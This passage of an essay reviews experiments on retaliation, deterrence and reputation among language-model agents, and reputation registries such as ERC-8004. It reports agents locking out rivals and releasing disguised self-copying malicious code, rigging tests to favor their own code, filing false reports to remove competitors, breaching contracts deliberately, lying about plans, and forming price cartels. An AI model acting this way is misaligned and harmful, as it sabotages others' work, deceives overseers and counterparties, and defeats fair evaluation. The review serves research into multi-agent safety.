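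This test may have been unable to detect revenge, however. The punishers were anonymous. Teo prints the instructions for the punishment decision, which list what everyone contributed that round but don't mention earlier punishment. If the agents saw nothing else, they had no way of knowing they had been punished.

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let agents write their own rules. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played one of three games. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rules, and the group adopted those that won a majority. In 30 runs, no agent proposed that players punish one another at their own expense, though agents did propose minimum contributions and a 5 percent penalty for contributing too little.

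The researchers also ran an automated search that tested many sets of rules before the game began. For the public goods game, the search produced instructions to contribute everything and to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less. Agents with these instructions scored 0.47 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and lack of harm, compared with 0.38 for agents that wrote their own rules. Punishment may explain little of the higher score, because the agents were also told directly to contribute.

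In one version of the game, each token contributed to the pool shrank to three quarters of a token, so contributing destroyed value. The agents with fixed instructions kept contributing and now did worst, with 0.48 against 0.54 for those that wrote their own rules. A developer who wants an agent to retaliate will probably have to build that in, and will then need a way to turn it off, since the instruction can remain in force after it stops being useful, as norms of honor are said to have done.

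Agents punished much more often in an experiment that used them as stand-ins for people. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) gave each GPT-4o agent an invented background and personality. Each agent watched another player keep all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Agents punished 64.8 percent of the time when they knew their next partner would learn of the decision, and 48.9 percent of the time when it stayed private.

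The gap of 16 percentage points suggests that the agents responded to the chance of earning a reputation, though about half punished even without that chance. The insulted southerners in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reacted no more strongly in front of witnesses. But the agents' punishment rates depend heavily on the personalities that the researchers wrote for them. Without those personalities, GPT-4o agents punished every time. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, which also offered rewards, agents running on the same model almost never punished. GPT-4o seems to have no fixed rate of punishment, so a predator could learn little about an agent's r, the chance that it retaliates, from knowing that the agent runs on this model.

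Punishing earned these agents a reputation for trustworthiness. Their next partners entrusted about 50 percent of their money to punishers and 41 percent to the others, and the punishers did return a larger share. The partners made this distinction only if their instructions had prompted them to consider what kind of person they were dealing with; otherwise, they sent both groups about the same share. A potential thief that ignored records in this way would not be deterred even by a record of retaliating every time.

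### Refusing to go on

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in this research: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played both customer and supplier in an 11-week catering contract that nobody enforced. The customer paid in some weeks, and the supplier cooked and delivered in others. When the other side, played by a simple program, broke the contract first, the models broke it in return in 89.5 to 100 percent of games.

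That is a high rate of retaliation in the everyday sense, but it isn't costly retaliation. A supplier that stops cooking for a customer who doesn't pay saves the price of the ingredients. In this game, stopping was the most profitable response to a partner that had stopped meeting its obligations, and Claude Opus 5 lost money as a supplier because it was slow to stop. Neither side could pay to harm the other.

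The experiment does show that recent models notice a breach and act on it. They were less inclined to threaten in advance. When the agents negotiated their own contracts, they could have included a clause that ended the contract after any violation, but they left out this and every other provision for things going wrong unless the researchers told them to include such provisions.

### Does a record restrain them?

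*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares direct experience of a partner with a record of how the partner treated others. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played four games in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates. Results are scaled so that 0 is what players earn if all cheat and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

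| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single encounter | 0.07 |
| Repeated encounters with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners, with a record of their own recent actions | 0.32 |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their earlier partners | 0.23 |

In theory, a record can support full cooperation in these games just as repeated encounters can, but in practice it worked about half as well. Mediators and binding payments scored 0.70 and 0.80, respectively. Both are forms of external enforcement, because they depend on a trusted party to carry out what the agents agreed.

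The weak result for the fuller record is a problem for agents that retaliate. If a record shows only that an agent refused to cooperate, onlookers can't tell whether it was cheating an honest partner or punishing a cheat. Adding the partners' histories should have let them tell the difference, but the score fell slightly, though the fall is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. These models may therefore have trouble distinguishing the cheats an agent punished from its honest partners, even when the record includes the evidence they need.

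Agents shown a partner's record cheated 80 to 100 percent of the time if that partner had cheated in the previous round. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, though under Friedman and Resnick's theory they should do the opposite. But players had no history only in the first round, so the difference may reflect a decline in cooperation over time. If agents do treat real newcomers this generously, cheaters could gain a lot by whitewashing.

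Gossip in plain language worked better. In the main game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one agent could pay to help another that it would never meet again. Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, while GPT-4o Mini helped 36 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 percent. When each recipient could post a public message about the donor, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism, helping rose to between 60 and 100 percent, depending on the model.

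The wording of the messages seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number meant approval. Even then, several models did worse than with messages. From a written judgment, readers learn both what happened and what to think of it. An avenger might also benefit from explaining whom it attacked and why, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

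The researchers added two colluding agents that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders because they checked the gossip against their own experience. They also gradually stopped helping an agent that never helped anyone. But refusing to help saves money, so punishment in this game is free.

Ratings were less effective in a simulated shop. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for both sellers and buyers. A seller made $4 on a good product and $1 on a poor one if it described them honestly, but $6 on a poor one it described as good. The deceived buyer lost $4 and could respond only with a bad rating, which other buyers saw after a delay. On average, about 46 of 357 sales were deceptive.

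Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. In 43 percent of cases the sellers intended to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings were visible, and in 63 percent they intended to return under a new identity. They offered about 48 poor-quality products in the first round and only 10 to 13 in each later one, which fits the plan to exploit the early rounds, although they may have described some of these products honestly.

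Deceptive sales fell to 14 out of 462 when sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit if the claim was false. A successful challenge left the seller $2 worse off than if it had sold nothing. The buyer punishes the cheat but earns $7 by doing so, and the platform checks the product and transfers the money, so this is not costly retaliation without an outside enforcer. The check also prevents buyers from profiting by challenging honest sellers. That kind of abuse seems to have undermined cooperation when experimenters paid people to punish.

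The deposits gave less protection when the researchers simulated a price war by sending sellers messages about competitors' aggressive price-cutting. Sellers then made about 8 deceptive sales with deposits and 10 without. Even a working enforcer may have difficulty preventing deception when honest sales earn little profit.

### How far ahead agents look

By the reasoning behind Selten's paradox, knowing which encounter is the last should undermine cooperation from the start. This happens among some language-model agents but not others, depending on the model.

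The largest Qwen model Teo tested contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another than when the game had exactly ten rounds. But when the instructions said that the current round was the last, it kept contributing as before in all but one version of the test. The smaller models ignored whether the game had a fixed end. Teo concludes that the large model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and did not reason backward from a known ending. He adds that more capable models did cheat in the last round in another researcher's tests.

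The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments behaved much more as theory predicts. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they mostly refused to help, even with gossip, while some of the ordinary chat models kept helping. In open-ended games, cooperation generally rose with the discount factor stated in the instructions, especially among reasoning models. These models can therefore take account of a stated discount factor, but the experiments don't show whether an agent on a real task behaves as if it had a low or high one when none is stated.

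Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70 and 90 percent in a prisoner's dilemma. This made little difference when agents kept the same partner. When partners changed and agents relied on records, they cooperated more if another round was less likely. Theory predicts the reverse, because a lower chance of another round gives players less reason to protect their reputations. Agents also cooperated more when records were shorter, and the researchers suspect that the models handle long histories badly. Games that end sooner produce less history, so this might also explain part of the increase in cooperation when another round was less likely.

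With recent models, the risk of a breach is greatest at the last step of a deal. In Sajja and colleagues' games, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a customer, broke its contract with a cooperative supplier 90 percent of the time, typically by withholding the final payment once it had received all the goods. The supplier was a program that detected every missed payment (p = 1) and always stopped performing after a breach (r = 1), but after the last delivery it had nothing left to withhold (L = 0). In Lei and colleagues' market, every GPT-4o seller also planned to exploit the final rounds.

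These breaches were mostly deliberate. Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help analyze the agents' reasoning and classed 94 percent of customers' breaches as intentional, compared with 56 percent of suppliers'. Making the contracts easier to fulfill did not reduce breaches. They fell to about 3 to 13 percent of games when agents were instructed not to break the contract first or told that the two sides would deal with each other again. Telling an agent about future dealings is easy, but the other side's principal writes that agent's instructions and may prefer the extra profit from a breach.

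All of these experiments gave both sides the same time horizon. They didn't test what a patient agent does when it knows that its victim will shut down in an hour, which is the case where theory predicts the victim is least protected.

### When accusation becomes a weapon

An agent can also harm a rival by getting someone else to punish it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, built three simulated settings where this was possible. In one, agents advertised products on social media; in another, chatbot services competed for users; and in the third, fishing companies shared a lake. Each had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's ban on deceptive advertising. Agents could report a competitor for breaking the rules, and the platform could then remove it. A removed competitor earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

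The agents ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, and the researchers repeated part of the work with GPT-OSS-120B. Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training the model further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games. They instructed other bad agents to win at all costs, and in some versions the instructions included a hint or an explicit order to misuse the reports.

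In the first version, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The bad agents with further training filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, and the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these bad agents to file false reports. Some of them wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors, which the good agents never did. A few tried to persuade others to file reports, or threatened competitors.

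In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. A company that takes too many fish leaves fewer for everyone, so even a selfish competitor gains by reporting it, but an advertiser gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not. Agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports even in the fishing setting that most companies were gone within three rounds.

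False reports are a form of predation in this system, and an agent that files one gives up nothing and risks nothing. Ye and Steinhardt first had a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, check each report before the platform acted on it. This helped, but a false accuser could try again in the next round. They then had the platform remove any agent whose report failed the check. That deterred liars, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or that the checker had misjudged.

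Their next design gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. If v of its reports proved true and f proved false, its reliability is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a reliability of two thirds. The platform adds up the reliability of everyone who has reported a given agent and checks the accusation only when the total reaches two thirds, so one report from a new agent is enough. An agent with three false reports and no true ones has a reliability of one third, so it would need to report the same target twice to trigger a check on its own.

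An agent can get around this by mixing true and false reports. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its reliability never falls below one third. Ye and Steinhardt prevented this by making each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second counts as 6 and the third as 9. After three false reports, an agent's reliability is about 0.1, and it would have to report the same target seven times to trigger a check.

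The table gives results for the bad agents that received further training. The score reflects how much faster a system removed agents that broke the rules than it removed agents that followed them. Random removal would score 1.

| What the platform does | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
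| Checks, and removes false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weighs reports by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weighs by reliability, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing false accusers worked best in several cases where the bad agents had instructions to abuse the reports, because they lied so often that they were soon caught. Removal did worse than chance against bad agents that lied more selectively about competing chatbots. A designer who doesn't know what kind of opponent to expect would be safer reducing a false accuser's influence than removing it.

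The platform is an external enforcer, but agents without one would face a similar problem if they came to accept revenge as legitimate, because an agent could rob a rival and claim to be retaliating. Onlookers could judge such claims by how often the agent's earlier accusations had proved true, and an escalating penalty would stop it from hiding a few lies among many honest complaints. Somebody would still have to check the accusations, which is difficult without access to both sides' records. Agents would also need lasting identities. The agents in these simulations could not change their names, but in an open environment an accuser whose reliability had fallen to 0.1 could register again and start back at two thirds.

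## Experiments in which AI agents can rob or sabotage one another

In most games that researchers have given language models, the worst an agent can do is cheat a partner or refuse to help. A few experiments let agents take one another's resources, destroy one another's work or shut a rival out completely. In some of these, the victim can also retaliate, which makes them more like the herder's situation.

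### Three orders for one server

The most realistic of these experiments comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which the company tested its own Claude models. Anthropic based the design on behavior it had seen in real use. It started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). It told all three to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, but assigned each a different programming language. At first no copy knew the others existed. The copies had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

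All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and released malicious code that copied itself. They disguised some of this code as the work of another agent, which would make the real attacker harder to identify.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one copy cut off the others' access to the machine. Some ended in passivity, when all but one of the three copies refused to go on. Others ended in a truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest were never resolved.

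The results differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. When Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled, they usually did so within two hours.

In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one copy locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. The 98 percent therefore probably includes cases where one side had already won. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not always better at avoiding conflict and can take forceful action sooner.

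Copies that made peace often left apologies in the shared files, removed their malicious code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one contest, the copy working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their instructions. A truce like this ends the damage, but two of the three users don't get what they asked for.

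### Did striking back help?

If retaliation deterred sabotage, copies that struck back should have suffered fewer attacks afterwards than copies that did not. Sorting episodes by how they ended can't show whether this happened. Anthropic's description suggests that retaliation made the conflict worse at first, because the copies used increasingly aggressive methods against one another. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often kept escalating until one copy won or time ran out, which Anthropic attributes to their failure to consider what the other copies were trying to do.

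The truces seem to have come more from understanding than from fear. Copies reached them when they realized that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Still, the fighting may have helped. One Mythos Preview copy considered cutting off its rivals because the alternative might be an endless war that left the program unusable. An agent that expects such a war has a reason to negotiate even if it does not fear any particular act of revenge. Researchers could separate these causes by repeating the experiment without the means of retaliation, or by telling the copies about the conflicting orders at the start.

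Three copies of Mythos 5 may also find it easier to agree than three agents from different companies would. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model tend to act alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time.

No reputation carried over from one episode to the next, so a copy that had fought hard gained nothing from it in later episodes. Anthropic says, in discussing how agents decide whom to believe, that they enter the market with "no reputation to lose".

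### When the victim can't hit back

An agent that locks its rivals out has also taken away their means of retaliating. Let s be the probability that an attack disables the victim before it can respond. The attacker then holds back only if

g < (1 − s) × p × r × L.

With the herder's numbers and certain revenge, the attacker's expected loss is 20 × (1 − s), where s is the share of attacks that disable the victim. This loss exceeds the gain of 10 only if s is below 0.5, so even a perfect reputation for revenge does not deter attackers if more than half of all attacks disable the victim. An agent that is this easy to disable might do better to keep backups or to let someone else retaliate on its behalf.

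Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested lethal attacks in an adaptation of Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures foraging on a grid. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. Staying still used one unit per step and moving used two. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy. The researchers gave the agents no goal, not even survival. A second version added one sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

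| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, with "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage appears to come from six trials, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five trials under the standard instructions and in one with the extra sentence. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. The attacks are weak evidence of the survival instinct that Masumori and Ikegami infer from them, because the tendency to attack may depend on a single sentence in the instructions.

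A dead victim can't retaliate, and no one else was there to see the killing, so neither fear of retaliation nor the victim's reputation can explain why five of the eight models never attacked. One of the five, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3 percent of trials. Deterrence would matter for the three models that did attack, and for any agent whose principal had told it to steal.

One agent's stated reasons for attacking another included the other's earlier attack on it, its own low energy, and the lack of food, so revenge was at most part of the motive. In larger simulations with up to 60 agents, each agent could identify its attackers from a list. But its own notes disappeared after three steps, so it would have had trouble remembering for long which neighbors were dangerous.

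### A memory for lies

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), victims had more chance to recover. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini, each with about five neighbors, built up industry and military units for at most 40 turns. An agent could attack a neighbor with a smaller army. For example, if the attacker had 8 military units and the neighbor had 5, each lost 5, and the attacker could use its remaining 3 to seize up to 3 units of industry. An agent with no industry left was out of the game. Industry and large armies could also use up a shared stock of natural resources, in which case everyone lost. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could replenish the stock.

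Under these rules, a defeated agent has no army left and must rebuild before it can retaliate. That delay weakens the threat, especially against an impatient attacker. But the attacker in the example is left with only 3 units, so a third agent could easily attack it.

Attacks almost tripled when agents could see their neighbors' holdings. Agents that can count a neighbor's army have less need to know how that neighbor behaved in the past than the agents in Nowak and colleagues' simulation, which saw only reputations.

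In some versions, agents announced whom they planned to attack next, if anyone, and their announcements did not have to be true. About 44 percent were false even when the instructions did not mention lying, and 65 percent when the instructions allowed it. In most of the false announcements, the agent named a target and then attacked someone else or no one. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most 2 percent of announcements.

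The researchers then showed some agents a summary of how truthful each neighbor had been. The proportion of games in which the shared stock ran out fell from 13 percent to zero. The survival rate rose from 26 to 32 percent, or from 40 to 47 percent when the instructions allowed lying. Broken promises of peace became even rarer. But the number of attacks hardly changed, at well over 300 a game.

A record of retaliation might still reduce attacks, because the summary covered only whether agents did what they had announced. An agent that carried out every threat and one that kept every promise of peace would both have had perfect records, although the first would have been far more dangerous to provoke. The summary also did not distinguish unprovoked attacks from revenge. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that agents may have avoided breaking promises of peace because they had learned from their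 training text to fear retaliation, but did not test this.

### Order through submission

An older experiment shows how robbery can decline without any successful revenge. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang et al., 2024) placed nine agents running on GPT-3.5, a long-obsolete model, in a world with little food. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob or donate. The victim of a robbery could concede or resist, with a chance of winning that depended on the two agents' strengths. If it conceded, the robber could permanently take whatever it wanted from the victim, which could expect protection from other robbers in return.

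In the run that the researchers describe in detail, robberies at first made up more than 60 percent of all actions. More and more agents conceded, and by day 21 all the others had submitted to a single agent. Robbery then declined while farming and trade increased. All four runs with the standard settings ended with a single ruler. Dai and colleagues compare this to Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by giving up their freedom to a sovereign.

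The agents ended up with an enforcer, which had started out as one of the robbers. Order no longer depended on each victim's readiness to fight, which is what maintains it in a culture of honor.

The rules also favored submission over revenge. An agent that resisted and failed lost social standing as well as property, whereas defeated defenders in Nowak and colleagues' simulation gained reputation. Agents remembered only events they took part in, so a robber could not find out how its next victim had treated other robbers. The researchers also wrote a desire for peace into the instructions and described conceding as a way to get protection.

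Memory still affected the agents' behavior. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events, but when they could remember only one day, the group took more than 90 days on average to submit to a single ruler, presumably because agents kept forgetting who usually won. Agents with longer memories also tended to rob less before anyone had conceded. This fits the idea that past defeats discourage robbers, though it could also mean that the agents had learned to value farming.

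### Broken truces among sellers

Competing businesses can harm one another without theft or sabotage. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, several models each run a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year and try to earn the most money. In a July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under human names. They knew their competitors were AI models, but not which model used which name. They could also complain to a "management" that replied to every report but never intervened.

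One episode from that round looks like a feud. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water the next day. It accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol, then lowered its price to $2.14. Sol responded by asking management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

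Opus 5 retaliated in the everyday sense by matching Sol's price, but this wasn't costly. Opus 5 gave up one cent of a 65-cent profit on each bottle and had a chance to win back its customers. Costly retaliation would have meant selling below $1.50, at a loss, to take customers from Sol, as in the price war of the chain-store game.

Opus 5 was an offender as well as a victim. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Miranda (2026) reports in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* that Opus 5 also made threats. Most of the agreements were not worth protecting, because if fear of revenge had made sellers keep them, they would have formed a stable cartel at customers' expense.

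Agents may not need threats or conversation to form a cartel. In a separate pricing experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched one another's public prices to the penny. When prices are public, p equals 1 because everyone can see who cut first, and a competitor can respond at once.

The Arena results also show how quickly knowledge about a model can go out of date. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier models had. Its successor, Opus 5, proposed or joined one in all six of its Arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, which was out by September, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A competitor that judged Opus 5.5 by Opus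 5's record would have wrongly expected it to collude. A reputation for retaliation attached to a model's name could likewise mislead competitors after an update.

### Threats and deadlines

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, where they could do one another far more harm than vending machine operators can. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The leaders remembered an opponent's recent behavior best, but they also remembered serious betrayals from earlier turns.

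Threats rarely worked. Payne counted 268 moves at the nuclear level, including threats and shows of force, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of them. They de-escalated after 18 percent of the moves that actually used nuclear weapons. The few successes came from leaders that had already shown they would follow through. This supports the idea that past action makes a threat believable, although the number of cases is small.

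The low success rate does not show that threats of retaliation seldom deter, because every game began with a crisis already under way, and the threats mostly aimed to make an opponent give up something it was already fighting for. A would-be thief who is deterred, by contrast, gives up nothing he already has. No model in the tournament ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing, so a threat could at best reduce the violence.

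GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint hurt it in games without a deadline. It usually announced mild actions and carried them out, so opponents learned that they could safely escalate. It lost all four of these games against other models, even though it had the larger nuclear arsenal. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

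In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, cited that restraint as a reason to expect no nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 then ordered a large nuclear attack on the last turn, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war. This is another example of the last-encounter problem. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. If the deadline effect is real, a record of retaliation could similarly mislead other agents once an agent nears the end of its task.

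A visible record didn't always help opponents. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at the middle levels of escalation, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents didn't adapt to this pattern, although they could have found it in their memories of earlier turns.

Payne also argues that conflict speeds up when both sides are credible, but the evidence is three games in which a model played itself, and their results are too mixed to establish the claim. Two copies of Claude, which opponents rated as highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which had similar ratings, reached it on turn 6 and played for 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini, which was rated much less credible, reached it on turn 1.

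### The missing record of retaliation

Agents in several of these experiments could learn about a rival during a game, but they started the next game knowing nothing about one another. None of the experiments varied whether a potential attacker could see how its target had responded to earlier attacks. The experiments on theft among people also lack this comparison.

Anthropic's experiment could be adapted to test this. One copy would have a lasting name and a log of earlier episodes. In half the new episodes, the log would record that it had retaliated against everyone who sabotaged it, even though this delayed its own work. In the other half, the log would record that it had been attacked just as often but never retaliated. Researchers would measure the share of episodes in which a newcomer attacked first, so a truce after an hour of sabotage would not count as deterrence. With 120 episodes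 in each half, they would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in that share from 50 to 32 percent.

The same design could test the main obstacles to deterrence. Researchers could let some attackers return under a new name, or give some only ten minutes to work and others four hours. They could also put false entries in some logs, since an agent with no history of revenge would have reason to invent one. Models differ widely in how well they cope with false information. In another Anthropic test, agents chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied most often, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

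## Deployed systems without a common arbiter

Researchers decide what agents can learn about one another in an experiment, but outside the laboratory somebody has to build a record of how agents behave, and other people can tamper with it. The largest open attempt to build such a record so far is ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. No company decides who may register. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026.

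### A public register of agents

Registering gives an agent a numbered token that can point to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. Whoever holds the token owns the identity and can sell it or give it away. A second registry stores ratings. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorized operators can attach a number and two labels of their choosing to the agent. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible.

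Xihan Xiong and colleagues measured how people were using the system on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
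| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

To find Sybil reviewers, the researchers traced where each reviewer's account got its first money and flagged accounts that led back to the same source. This could also flag unrelated reviewers who withdrew money from the same exchange. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels on one agent after another, which looks more like the work of a script than of separate customers.

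Few ratings include evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A later draft of the Ethereum standard, *ERC-8004*, required an agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it, though the drafters acknowledged that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The contract that Xiong and colleagues studied doesn't require this permission.

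One rating can also outweigh all the others, because the built-in summary is a plain average and ratings have practically no limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Readers can ignore absurd values, but even with ratings capped at 100, one more top rating was enough to bring the median agent's average to 90.

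The register has since grown a great deal. ASPERN's live count, *rating changes*, showed about 2.36 million registrations in early December 2026. Ten addresses had written 34 percent of the ratings, and 92 percent of rated agents had only one reviewer.

An agent might want to use this register to warn off thieves. The herder needed at most six acts of revenge to convince thieves, and posting six false reports of revenge would cost about 33 cents on Ethereum and less than 2 cents on Base. Weak agents could easily afford that, so a sensible thief would ignore such reports even when they were true. A rival could just as cheaply report that the avenger always gives in.

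The same weakness affects conduct reputation, but customers can start with a small order to see what they get, while a thief has no similarly safe way to test whether a victim will retaliate. Selling tokens adds another problem, because the ratings go with the token and the new owner may not intend to retaliate.

These faults in how people now use the register have probably done little damage so far, since the median agent on Base for which the researchers could trace payments had received only 70 cents in total. The researchers recommend that reviewers prove they paid for a service, and that the register limit the influence of accounts funded from the same source. Proof of payment would do little for an avenger, though, because a theft leaves no record of payment for a service.

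A reputation service with a central operator could screen ratings, but its design may still suit retaliation badly. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. In simulations, Cairn coped with slanderers while they were a minority, but failed abruptly as they approached half of the raters. It halves the weight of evidence every three days, which makes sense for rating tools that may soon break. Under its formula, six full reports give a confidence of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nine days without new reports reduce this to 0.2. If Cairn recorded retaliation, an agent whose reputation deterred every attack would generate no new reports, and would lose that reputation within a couple of weeks.

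### Limiting what a stranger can take

*AgentValve* instead caps how much honest agents can lose to dishonest ones. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to agents it knows, and a payment to a stranger goes through only if a chain of these links has enough unused capacity. The payment ties up that capacity until the buyer reports back. A good report frees it, and a bad one uses it up permanently. If honest agents have extended two links worth 10 each to a dishonest group, they can never have more than 20 at risk, even if the group invents thousands of members who all vouch for one another.

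A malicious buyer could pay honest sellers and then file bad reports to use up other agents' capacity. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of the chains. With a maximum of four links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of their combined capacity. The system also needs a few agents that everyone trusts at the start, so somebody still has to choose them.

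A cap on losses also makes deterrence easier. The herder's thief gains 10 and stays away only if he thinks there is a better-than-even chance of revenge once he is identified. If a cap reduced his gain to 5, a one-in-four chance would be enough. But AgentValve covers only payments, and an agent can still lose files or working time to a saboteur.

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system from 2001, keeps the stakes small in another way, by breaking an exchange into many pieces. Each program uploads mainly to those that have recently sent it data fastest, and updates that choice every few seconds, so a program that stops sending soon stops receiving. Each program also occasionally uploads to a randomly chosen stranger to find better partners, which lets someone who never shares still download files, though usually slowly. None of this requires a reputation, because the response comes within seconds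 and from the same partner. It isn't costly retaliation either, since refusing to upload saves bandwidth. Like the threat of losing partners, this kind of tit-for-tat doesn't deter a thief who wants nothing more from his victim.

### Traps for trading bots

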